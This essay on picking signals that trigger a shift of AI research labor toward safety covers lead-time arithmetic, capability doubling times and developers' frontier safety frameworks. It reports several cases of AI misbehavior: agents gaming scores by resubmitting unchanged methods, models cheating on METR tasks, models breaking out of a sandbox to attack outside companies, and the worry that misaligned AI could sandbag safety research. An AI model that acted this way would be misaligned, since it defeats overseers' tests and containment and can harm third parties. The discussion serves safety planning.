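# Choosing the signal that triggers a shift of AI research labor toward safety

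## What a trigger for shifting research labor is

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering done by AI systems, with or without human direction. In its simplest form, an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps on its own) writes and debugs the code for an experiment that a person designed. In its most advanced form, AI systems would choose and run the experiments and build their own successors. AI companies are somewhere in between and moving quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that, by its own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from start to finish on a high-level prompt while a person oversees it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates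 AI systems, later examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Some of this labor goes to making AI systems safe rather than more capable. Safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities and bad behavior) and control (ways of monitoring and restricting a system that people can't yet trust). Some lists are broader, such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also includes the downstream effects of AI and the security of the testing infrastructure.

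A developer's safety share is the fraction of its research labor, human and automated, that goes to safety. Anthropic has published a similar measure, but for computing power rather than labor. In a sample week of July 2026, safety took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Both figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Some safety research also relies more on people than on compute, so the share of labor may well be higher.

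A developer might keep safety's share of research labor low now and plan to raise it later partly because of competition, since hours spent on safety aren't spent on the next model. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, warns that competitive pressure may pull companies away from investing in monitoring and control. A more defensible reason is timing. If AI researchers keep improving, a developer that waits gets more safety work per dollar and can do that work on the dangerous systems themselves, rather than on weaker predecessors that may not share their faults.

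Not everyone accepts this. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), safety work that draws on customers' compute comes early under the baseline assumptions. The pressure to keep building will also probably be greatest when the danger is greatest, so a vague intention to do more safety research later is worth little. A trigger is meant to turn that intention into a rule for when to make the shift.

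### Whether AI labor can do safety work

The rule is only worth having if AI systems can do useful safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct test of this so far. It covers ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

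The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the available improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A score of 0 matches the untrained model's result, and a score of 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that scored 0 on any one benchmark scored 0 overall. They also excluded methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

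On all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also devised methods, spending up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

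This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so noise alone would inflate it. A smaller experiment in the same paper seems more relevant to a trigger because a current model worked on a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it to 65% on an automated behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

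The limits matter more for a trigger than the successes. Agents can improve their scores only on benchmarks that exist, and the faults people fear most in future systems may be new or rare, or may show up only over days of work. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

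*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if every AI agent were honest. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving the developer confident in an unsafe system. I therefore wouldn't equate extra AI labor with extra safety, since it probably helps a lot with known, measurable faults but by an unknown amount with the rest.

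### The parts of a trigger

A trigger pairs a signal, the quantity or event that somebody watches, with a threshold, the value or event at which the share of research labor spent on safety must rise. It needs three other parts to work: a reader who measures the signal and declares that it has reached the threshold, a response that sets how far the share rises, and a release that sets when the share may fall back.

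*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum proposal, for example, specifies a signal, a threshold and a response. The signal is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite score of AI ability from the research organization Epoch AI. The threshold is 205 points; GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of ptd's reference case, scores 169. The response is to devote 25% of compute to safety, and more as capabilities grow.

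The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where by ptd's account safety often makes up 20 to 30% of capital costs. The threshold comes from comparing the damage done by accidents and attacks. The Chernobyl disaster cost about $700 billion, and ptd estimates that the worst AI attack so far cost $3–6 billion. The difference is seven or eight doublings, so if danger doubles with every 5 points of ECI, a Chernobyl-sized AI accident would become possible at an ECI of roughly 205. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, which is fair, but even a badly derived threshold gives people a specific figure to dispute.

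Reading the signal is hard because most of the evidence is inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators sensitive internal data and interviews with its researchers, then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. An outside group can therefore read the signal, but everyone else may have to trust its conclusions.

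A response also needs a specified source of labor, and cutting capability research does not by itself raise the safety share. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20% while 51% serves customers, leaving at most 29% for safety and everything else. According to Gan, taking compute from capability research allows more time for safety knowledge to develop before each new capability arrives, but makes customers wait longer for better models; taking it from customers does not change when capabilities arrive.

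It is easy to forget to specify when a developer may lower safety's share of research labor again after the trigger fires. If the developer can never lower it, even after a false alarm (the trigger fires although no danger is near), it has good reason to resist any low threshold. But if it can lower the share whenever it likes, it hasn't committed to much.

### Stopping, safeguarding and moving labor

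The same signal can trigger different responses. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and added safety monitoring that takes about 20% extra compute. The pause stops work but doesn't necessarily give anyone a safety problem to solve instead. The monitoring spends resources on safety, but to guard current systems rather than to learn how to make the next ones safe. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also proposes safeguards, for when agents significantly automate AI development. Developers would have to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are made, detect agents that misuse compute, and disclose certain dangers to their home governments. A trigger that moves labor toward safety could be used alongside any of these measures, or could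 take effect while training continues.

Developers' own policies also deal mostly with safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to protective measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a METR survey, counts twelve companies that have one. Automated AI research is one of the capabilities for which such policies, including Anthropic's, set thresholds. But searches turned up no developer that has published a trigger setting the share of research labor that goes to safety, though the policies' details could still contain one. The closest match is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where the company says it expects its published figures, including compute allocation, to shift if the industry coordinates on slowing down, but doesn't say by how much.

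### The Institute for Progress proposal

The Institute for Progress published its proposal on August 6, 2026, in response to a letter from over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter asked the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues found "pacing" vague and defined it conditionally. Under their definition, somebody specifies which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them through careful analysis. If a company's work exceeds a threshold, policy gives the company incentives to move compute and talent out of those activities.

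The resources could go to serving more customers and building new applications with existing AI, making AI models safer, or making society more resilient, for instance through better defenses against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. Fist and colleagues think explicit thresholds might also help people who disagree about the future reach a deal. Someone who expects automation to stall should not much mind a rule that applies only if automation continues.

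The Institute for Progress would leave most of the detail to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Department of Commerce. CAISI would write guidelines on risk thresholds, required levels of human oversight, and how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The institute also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and CAISI to place staff inside the companies, which would make it a plausible choice to monitor the trigger signal. As an incentive, CAISI could contract with companies to subsidize compute for their alignment teams.

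The proposal leaves most of what a working trigger needs unspecified. It gives no threshold values. A footnote offers examples, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a major encryption standard, or misalignment incidents that together cause a set amount of harm, but Fist and colleagues say these are illustrations, not proposals. They don't say how far the safety share should rise or how to divide resources among the three destinations, and their list of contents for the guidelines has no entry for release. A breach of a threshold also "would trigger consideration" of reallocation, not reallocation itself.

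Some of this is deliberate, since Fist and colleagues do not claim that today's automation justifies such a shift, and they see the main value of the guidelines in the planning. But the proposal as written is a plan for moving labor out of risky research, and safety is one of the places that labor might go. A company could follow it by selling more access to its existing models, without changing the share of labor it devotes to safety.

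### Five signals and four questions

Any fuller version has to choose a signal, and there are five main candidates:

- Dangerous-capability milestones, such as a model passing a test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.
- Measured speedup of AI research, either in how much more work researchers get done with AI or in how fast AI capabilities improve.
- Calendar dates, which fix the shift in advance whatever the models can do.
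- Estimates of catastrophic risk, where the share rises once the estimated probability of disaster passes some level.
- Warning incidents, such as the July 2026 episode in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attacked outside companies.

Four questions apply to each of them. The first is whether anyone can measure the signal well enough to act on it. The second is whether a developer can game it by changing the test, the definition or the timing. The third is whether the trigger can be missed, meaning that danger arrives before it fires or so soon afterwards that the extra labor comes too late to help. Making the threshold more sensitive to avoid missed triggers usually means accepting more false alarms. The fourth is how much lead time the signal gives, meaning the time between when it reaches the threshold and when the danger arrives.

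## How much lead time a trigger has to give

A trigger's lead time has to cover the developer's response time and still leave enough months for extra safety work to matter. Response time runs from when the signal reaches the threshold to when the extra labor is working on safety. It includes detecting that the threshold has been reached, deciding to act, and moving people, AI agents and computing power onto safety projects that are ready for them. If a developer needs three months to respond and the trigger gives three months of warning, the trigger is useless because it leaves no time for the extra work.

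Detection alone can take weeks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it. Deciding to shift researchers to safety and then moving them probably takes longer, since somebody has to overrule the people whose projects lose resources.

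### The formula and an example

Suppose a capability doubles every T months, and the trigger sits at a fraction f of the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. The capability then has to double log2(1/f) times before the danger arrives, so:

lead time = T × log2(1/f)

With T = 4 months and f = 1/4, two doublings remain, and the lead time is 8 months. If progress becomes twice as fast once the capability passes the trigger, each doubling takes 2 months and the lead time falls to 4 months.

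Halving the lead time can cut the extra safety work gained from a shift by much more than half. Consider a hypothetical developer that has 100 units of research labor a month and needs 3 months to respond to a trigger, after which safety's share rises from 5% to 40%. With an 8-month lead, it spends 3 months at 5 units and 5 months at 40, for a total of 215 units of safety work, compared with 40 without the shift. With a 4-month lead, it spends 3 months at 5 units and 1 month at 40, for a total of 55 units, compared with 20 without the shift. The extra work falls from 175 units to 35 because the response takes 3 months in either case.

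This assumes that labor stays fixed, which makes the fast scenario look somewhat worse than it should. If AI systems double the speed of progress, they might also double the developer's labor to 200 units a month, and the 4-month lead would then yield 110 units. If the developer could also respond in six weeks, the yield would return to 215 units. So in this example, acceleration is harmful to the extent that the response or the safety research itself fails to speed up with it.

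The least certain input is f, because nobody knows at what level a capability becomes dangerous. The formula can still be used to calculate how much an error in f would change the lead time. If the true danger level is half of what the developer assumed, the lead time shrinks by one doubling time, from 8 months to 4 in the example. If it is a quarter, the model reaches the danger level and the trigger at the same time. A test that understates the model's ability by half also shortens the lead time by one doubling time.

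Capability also rises in steps, with each new model, rather than smoothly. In early 2026, the length of software task that Anthropic's best model could complete half the time rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve with Claude Opus 4.6. If a trigger were set at a quarter of the dangerous level, a jump of that size could take a developer from just below the trigger to more than half the dangerous level in one release.

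### Which doubling time to use

The best-known source of values for T is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes, and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

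The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives 196 days over the full series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks matters too. METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and on the old tasks the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR corrected a calculation error in March, but the longer trends hardly changed. Poleg's *Old/New*, a chart built on METR's results file with data to April 2026, gives about 188 days for the full series and 129 since 2023.

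Other sources put the recent doubling time for software tasks at around four months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites METR for a figure of 4.2 months since late 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) covered on June 4, gives "roughly every four months". The examples in Anthropic's post go from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later, a slightly faster doubling of every 3.2 months, with most of the gain in the first year.

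The lead time also depends on which capability the developer watches. Hacking ability has its own trend, and estimates of it vary. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested offensive hacking with the help of ten professional security experts and found slower growth than AISI's February estimate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table applies the formula to each figure, with the trigger set at a quarter of the dangerous level.

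| Capability | Source and period | Doubling time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 13 months |
| Software tasks | METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 9 months |
| Software tasks | METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 6 months |
| Software tasks | Anthropic, June 2026 | about 4 months | 8 months |
| Hacking | AISI, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 16 months |
| Hacking | AISI, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 9 months |
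| Hacking | Lyptus in The Decoder, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 20 months |
| Hacking | Lyptus in The Decoder, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 11 months |

The same trigger on the same METR data therefore gives 6 or 13 months of lead time, depending on where the trend line starts. Planning with the shorter figure seems safer, though recent trends are based on few models and might not last. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest. But people tend to notice a faster trend late, as a METR researcher admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and METR considers its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

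### Whether progress speeds up after automation

These figures describe a period when people did most of the research. The lead time depends on what happens after the trigger, and a trigger for automated AI research may fire just as that research starts to accelerate further research.

In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) model the most worrying case. They assume that AI systems can do all of AI research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so only software improves. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. But ideas also get harder to find, which slows this progress.

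In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The first doubling therefore takes 2 months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs 6 papers, those two researchers will take 3 months, and if the one after needs 18, four researchers will take 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling needs only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months, and each later doubling is shorter than the last. Progress in the model then becomes infinite at month eight, though in reality physical limits would slow it at some point.

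Eth and Davidson express the balance as a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. At r = 1 growth is exponential. At r = 3 each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and at r = 0.7 it takes 35% longer.

Evidence on r is thin. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their own best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run. They put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60%. Training each new model also takes months, and they cite an estimate by Davidson that retraining might stretch the time from full automation to superhuman AI by a factor of one to three.

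For a trigger, r turns out to matter less than the pace at the start. Eth and Davidson imagine, mostly for illustration, that software doubles in one month when full automation arrives. If the developer sets its trigger at that point and danger is two doublings away, the lead time is about 49 days at r = 3 and 71 days at r = 0.7. The invented developer with its three-month response would miss both, even though the second case is a fizzle. If the first doubling took 4 months instead, the lead times would be 6.5 and 9.4 months. (A doubling of software in this model is also not a doubling of the time horizon, so nobody should carry the numbers straight over.)

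The main case for delay comes from *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). Standard growth models let progress go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible because some experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers help only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and combine their results. He therefore adds a limit, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time.

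Trammell's model has three possible outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes, but later. If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate forever. Trammell does not claim to know which case is correct, and says researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period and seeing at what size extra agents stop helping.

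Counting this as extra lead time would be a mistake, because even in the third case progress may be faster after automation than before. The limit presumably also applies to safety research, so a developer that suddenly puts eight times as much labor on safety should expect less than eight times the progress, and the 40 units a month in the example are probably worth less than they seem.

### What forecasters expect

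In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on this kind of acceleration. They asked 8 people with a background in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters" with strong records on general questions. The main question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier rate. Growth in effective compute reflects both spending on computing power and better algorithms. It is how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match the newer model with the older methods.

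The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Participants then had to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, and the medians became 20.5% and 18%. This nearly closed the gap between the groups, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their forecasts. Supposing that AI beat people at day-long research tasks would have changed either group's forecasts little, since many participants already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more skeptical.

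Only 18 people took part, and METR warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude and that participants may have understood the definitions differently. Still, a one-in-five chance is high enough to plan for. If a threefold speedup applied fully to the capability behind the trigger, the 8-month lead would shrink to less than 3 months, and the hypothetical developer would be too late.

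### Why the shift may have to come first

The outcome in the example was better when safety research sped up along with everything else. There are good reasons to doubt that it will, at least at first. An AI agent trying to make training cheaper or improve a coding tool can measure within hours whether it succeeded. Much of safety research has no such measure because its results are hard to check. Companies also have more to gain commercially from automating capability research than from automating safety research. And if the AI systems are misaligned, they would have the most reason to do poor work on purpose in safety research.

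On balance, capability research seems more likely than safety research to speed up first, but this is a judgment about many very different fields, and nobody has measured it. However, capability research needs a lot of computing power, especially for pretraining (the long first phase of a model's training), so extra labor may speed it up less. Safety work that is mostly engineering, such as building monitoring systems or tests for dangerous abilities, could also speed up early. A developer can influence the order by building tools and benchmarks for safety agents in advance or by letting its safety teams use a new model first.

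If it is right, waiting for the speedup sacrifices much of the safety work. Suppose again that progress doubles in speed when the capability reaches a quarter of the dangerous level, and that safety research gets no faster. A trigger at that point gives 4 months of lead time and 55 units of safety work. A trigger one doubling earlier, at an eighth of the dangerous level, adds 4 months at the old pace, bringing the totals back to 8 months and 215 units. If the speedup had already begun at an eighth, the earlier trigger would add only 2 months, and the total would be 135 units. Eth and Davidson similarly conclude, without the arithmetic, that by the time there are clear signs of an explosion, it might be too late to make the necessary changes.

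The amount of safety work a developer needs probably also changes over time. AI systems at roughly human level have limited ways to cause an irreversible disaster, since they would have to obtain money and computing power while hiding from a company that controls both. Far more capable systems might also need less safety work, because by then people and earlier AI systems would have worked out how to make them safe. The need may be greatest in between, when systems are somewhat smarter than people. That is also when the automation of research could be most uneven, with some fields far ahead of others.

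This picture is speculative, and a new way of building AI could make earlier safety methods obsolete just when developers thought the problem was getting easier. But it suggests measuring lead time to the start of the period when safety needs a large share of research labor, rather than to the first disaster. It also means that a developer can't judge how large that share will need to be from what is enough for today's models.

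### The price of a false alarm

The drawback of an earlier trigger is that the danger may turn out to be further away than the developer thought, or may never come. In the example, a false alarm moves 35 units of labor a month from capability research or other work to safety until the developer lowers the share again. Some of that safety work will still be useful later. The larger problem is probably that a developer that shifts alone may lose ground to a less careful rival. After two or three false alarms, its managers may also stop believing in the trigger.

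A missed trigger costs the extra safety work at the time when it would have been most useful, and in the worst case the result is a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed trigger and p the probability that danger is near. Shifting is worth it when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed trigger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should shift labor to safety once p, the probability that the shift is needed, exceeds about 5%. Most alarms could well be false at that threshold, but the rule would still be good. A release condition that lets the developer end a mistaken shift after a few months makes F, the harm from a false alarm, much smaller.

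People will disagree about M at least as much as about p. In the METR survey, experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, and a gap remained even when they assumed a threefold acceleration. The two groups could agree from the same test result on how much faster AI progress was about to become and still want the trigger in very different places.

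## Dangerous-capability milestones

A dangerous-capability milestone is a level of ability at which a model could cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. Developers have more practice with this signal than with the other four, because frontier safety frameworks consist mostly of such levels and the safeguards that go with them. But deciding whether a model has reached a level takes a lot of judgment, and the decision can come late.

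### How a developer reads a milestone

A developer starts with a threat, such as criminals using a model to break into a well-defended network. The developer then defines the ability that the threat requires, chooses tests for it, tries to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation), and decides whether the results show that the model has the ability.

OpenAI went through all of this in 2026 for Critical, the highest cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can meet the definition. The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

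OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of the model released as GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into attacks. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both. When the browser opened a file Astra had written, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI reported benchmark results for the access it plans to give people doing defensive security work, not for the default version. This elicits Astra's capabilities better, since a test of the default version would probably have measured its refusals as well as its skill.

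OpenAI explained the rating by describing Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which is one of the two ways to meet the definition. But the expert results it published cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI concluded from all its evidence that Astra met the level. This seems reasonable as a basis for safeguards, but another careful reader could have waited for more evidence.

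Anthropic relies on judgment even more openly. In 2024 it stopped using tests specified in advance and began requiring an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company still can't specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will settle the matter. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. A labor trigger tied to one of these thresholds would in effect fire when those two people agreed that a model had reached it.

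### What the thresholds set off today

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated that April, tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and calls for safeguards at its High and Critical levels. The current version of Anthropic's framework took effect on July 8, 2026, and has four thresholds, none of them for cyber. Google DeepMind (2025) uses Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

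| Developer and threshold | What it sets off |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic, known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filters on harmful requests, access controls, jailbreak testing, security against theft |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | At least equal protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
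| Anthropic, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Published reports on capabilities, behavior, monitoring and overall risk |
| Anthropic, automated research | Security research projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Safety and security measures, begun before the model reaches the level |

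None of these thresholds changes the share of AI research labor that goes to safety. Anthropic's plan for automated research comes closest, because under it the company would "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on security. But the plan gives no amount, and security is only one part of safety research.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the current framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. OpenAI has since added requirements outside the framework. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews can stop a model, and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but stopping a model doesn't by itself put more people or agents on safety work.

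OpenAI came close to a labor shift in August, largely as a side effect of a security measure. It had paused many Astra workloads until staff could move them into more secure computing environments, and it moved safety and alignment workloads first (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). This presumably raised safety's share of the work involving Astra for a while. A developer could do this deliberately by giving safety projects first use of a new model whenever the model reaches a milestone.

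### How much warning OpenAI's lower level gave

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on February 5, 2026, when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating as a precaution. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold.

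The High rating came almost seven months before the Critical one. If the hypothetical developer from the lead-time example had used High as its trigger, it would have done 3 months of safety work at 5 units a month and 4 months at 40, for a total of 175 units, compared with 35 without a shift. If it had waited until it could not rule out Critical, it would have had 25 days, which would have ended before anyone started the extra work.

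The seven-month lead time may be an overestimate, because serious harm occurred earlier. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so the models that did the damage had no Critical rating. The lead time from February to that attack is about five months, which gives 95 units of safety work, compared with 25 without a shift. If OpenAI had waited for firm proof that a model was High instead of acting as a precaution, the trigger would have fired later, or perhaps not at all before July.

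This is a single sequence from one domain at one company. In biology, OpenAI's models were approaching the High level in June 2025, and more than a year later neither the August nor the September post reports a Critical rating in that domain. A labor shift triggered by High in biology would have run for over a year, and it would be hard to tell whether the trigger had given a long lead time or a false alarm.

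### How developers miss milestones

A test saturates when models score too close to the maximum to be compared. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but a model twice as capable would get the same score. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen relevant material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text, and it used two previously unreported flaws. The replacement worked, but each time a developer changes the test, it has to decide what score on the new one corresponds to the old threshold.

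Biology has a worse version of this problem, which Anthropic (2026) called a "zone of ambiguity" when it rewrote its policy in February. Its models pass most of the quick, easy biology tests, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, because a model that answers correctly may not be able to help someone succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial of laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

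A trigger based on the quick tests would have fired some time ago, perhaps too early, while one based on laboratory trials would always rely on results from an older model. Anthropic put safeguards in place as a precaution while still uncertain. The same approach looks right for moving labor, since a developer can reverse a mistaken shift but can't recover months spent waiting for a trial.

A model's score may also understate its capability. For this reason, most frontier safety frameworks commit developers to full elicitation, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* documents. It is unclear how much effort that takes. Anthropic once specified 1% of compute, but in 2024 it replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries.

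Cheating makes the score even harder to interpret. METR's June 2026 measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider these figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the task without cheating, while counting the run as a success may credit the model with an ability it lacks.

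The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone would move the trigger date by about a year and a half. A 40-hour threshold would have triggered the shift under two of the scoring rules but not the third. Anyone who uses time horizons as a signal should decide how to score cheating before the model to be tested exists.

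OpenAI later measured this tendency by taking the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and planting tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Astra's scores may therefore be easier to interpret than its predecessor's, unless it realized it was being tested.

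Short tests can miss problems that only appear over long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work had revealed failures that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. The failures concerned the model's behavior rather than its abilities, but a developer that discovers them through use has already given the model access to its systems.

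Even with perfect tests, one release can jump past several levels. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and its next major model, Astra, Critical. If the company had defined five levels between them to get earlier warning, Astra might well have passed all five at once, and a trigger at any of them would have fired no sooner than one at Critical. Finer levels are useful only if models improve in similarly small steps, or if developers test partly trained models often enough to see when they reach each level.

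### Safety buffers

The usual remedy for all of these failures is to leave a buffer by setting the threshold for action below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind does this by applying safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical also served as a small buffer and led to immediate restrictions on Astra.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 used a 6× buffer, meaning that a test was supposed to trigger a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level.

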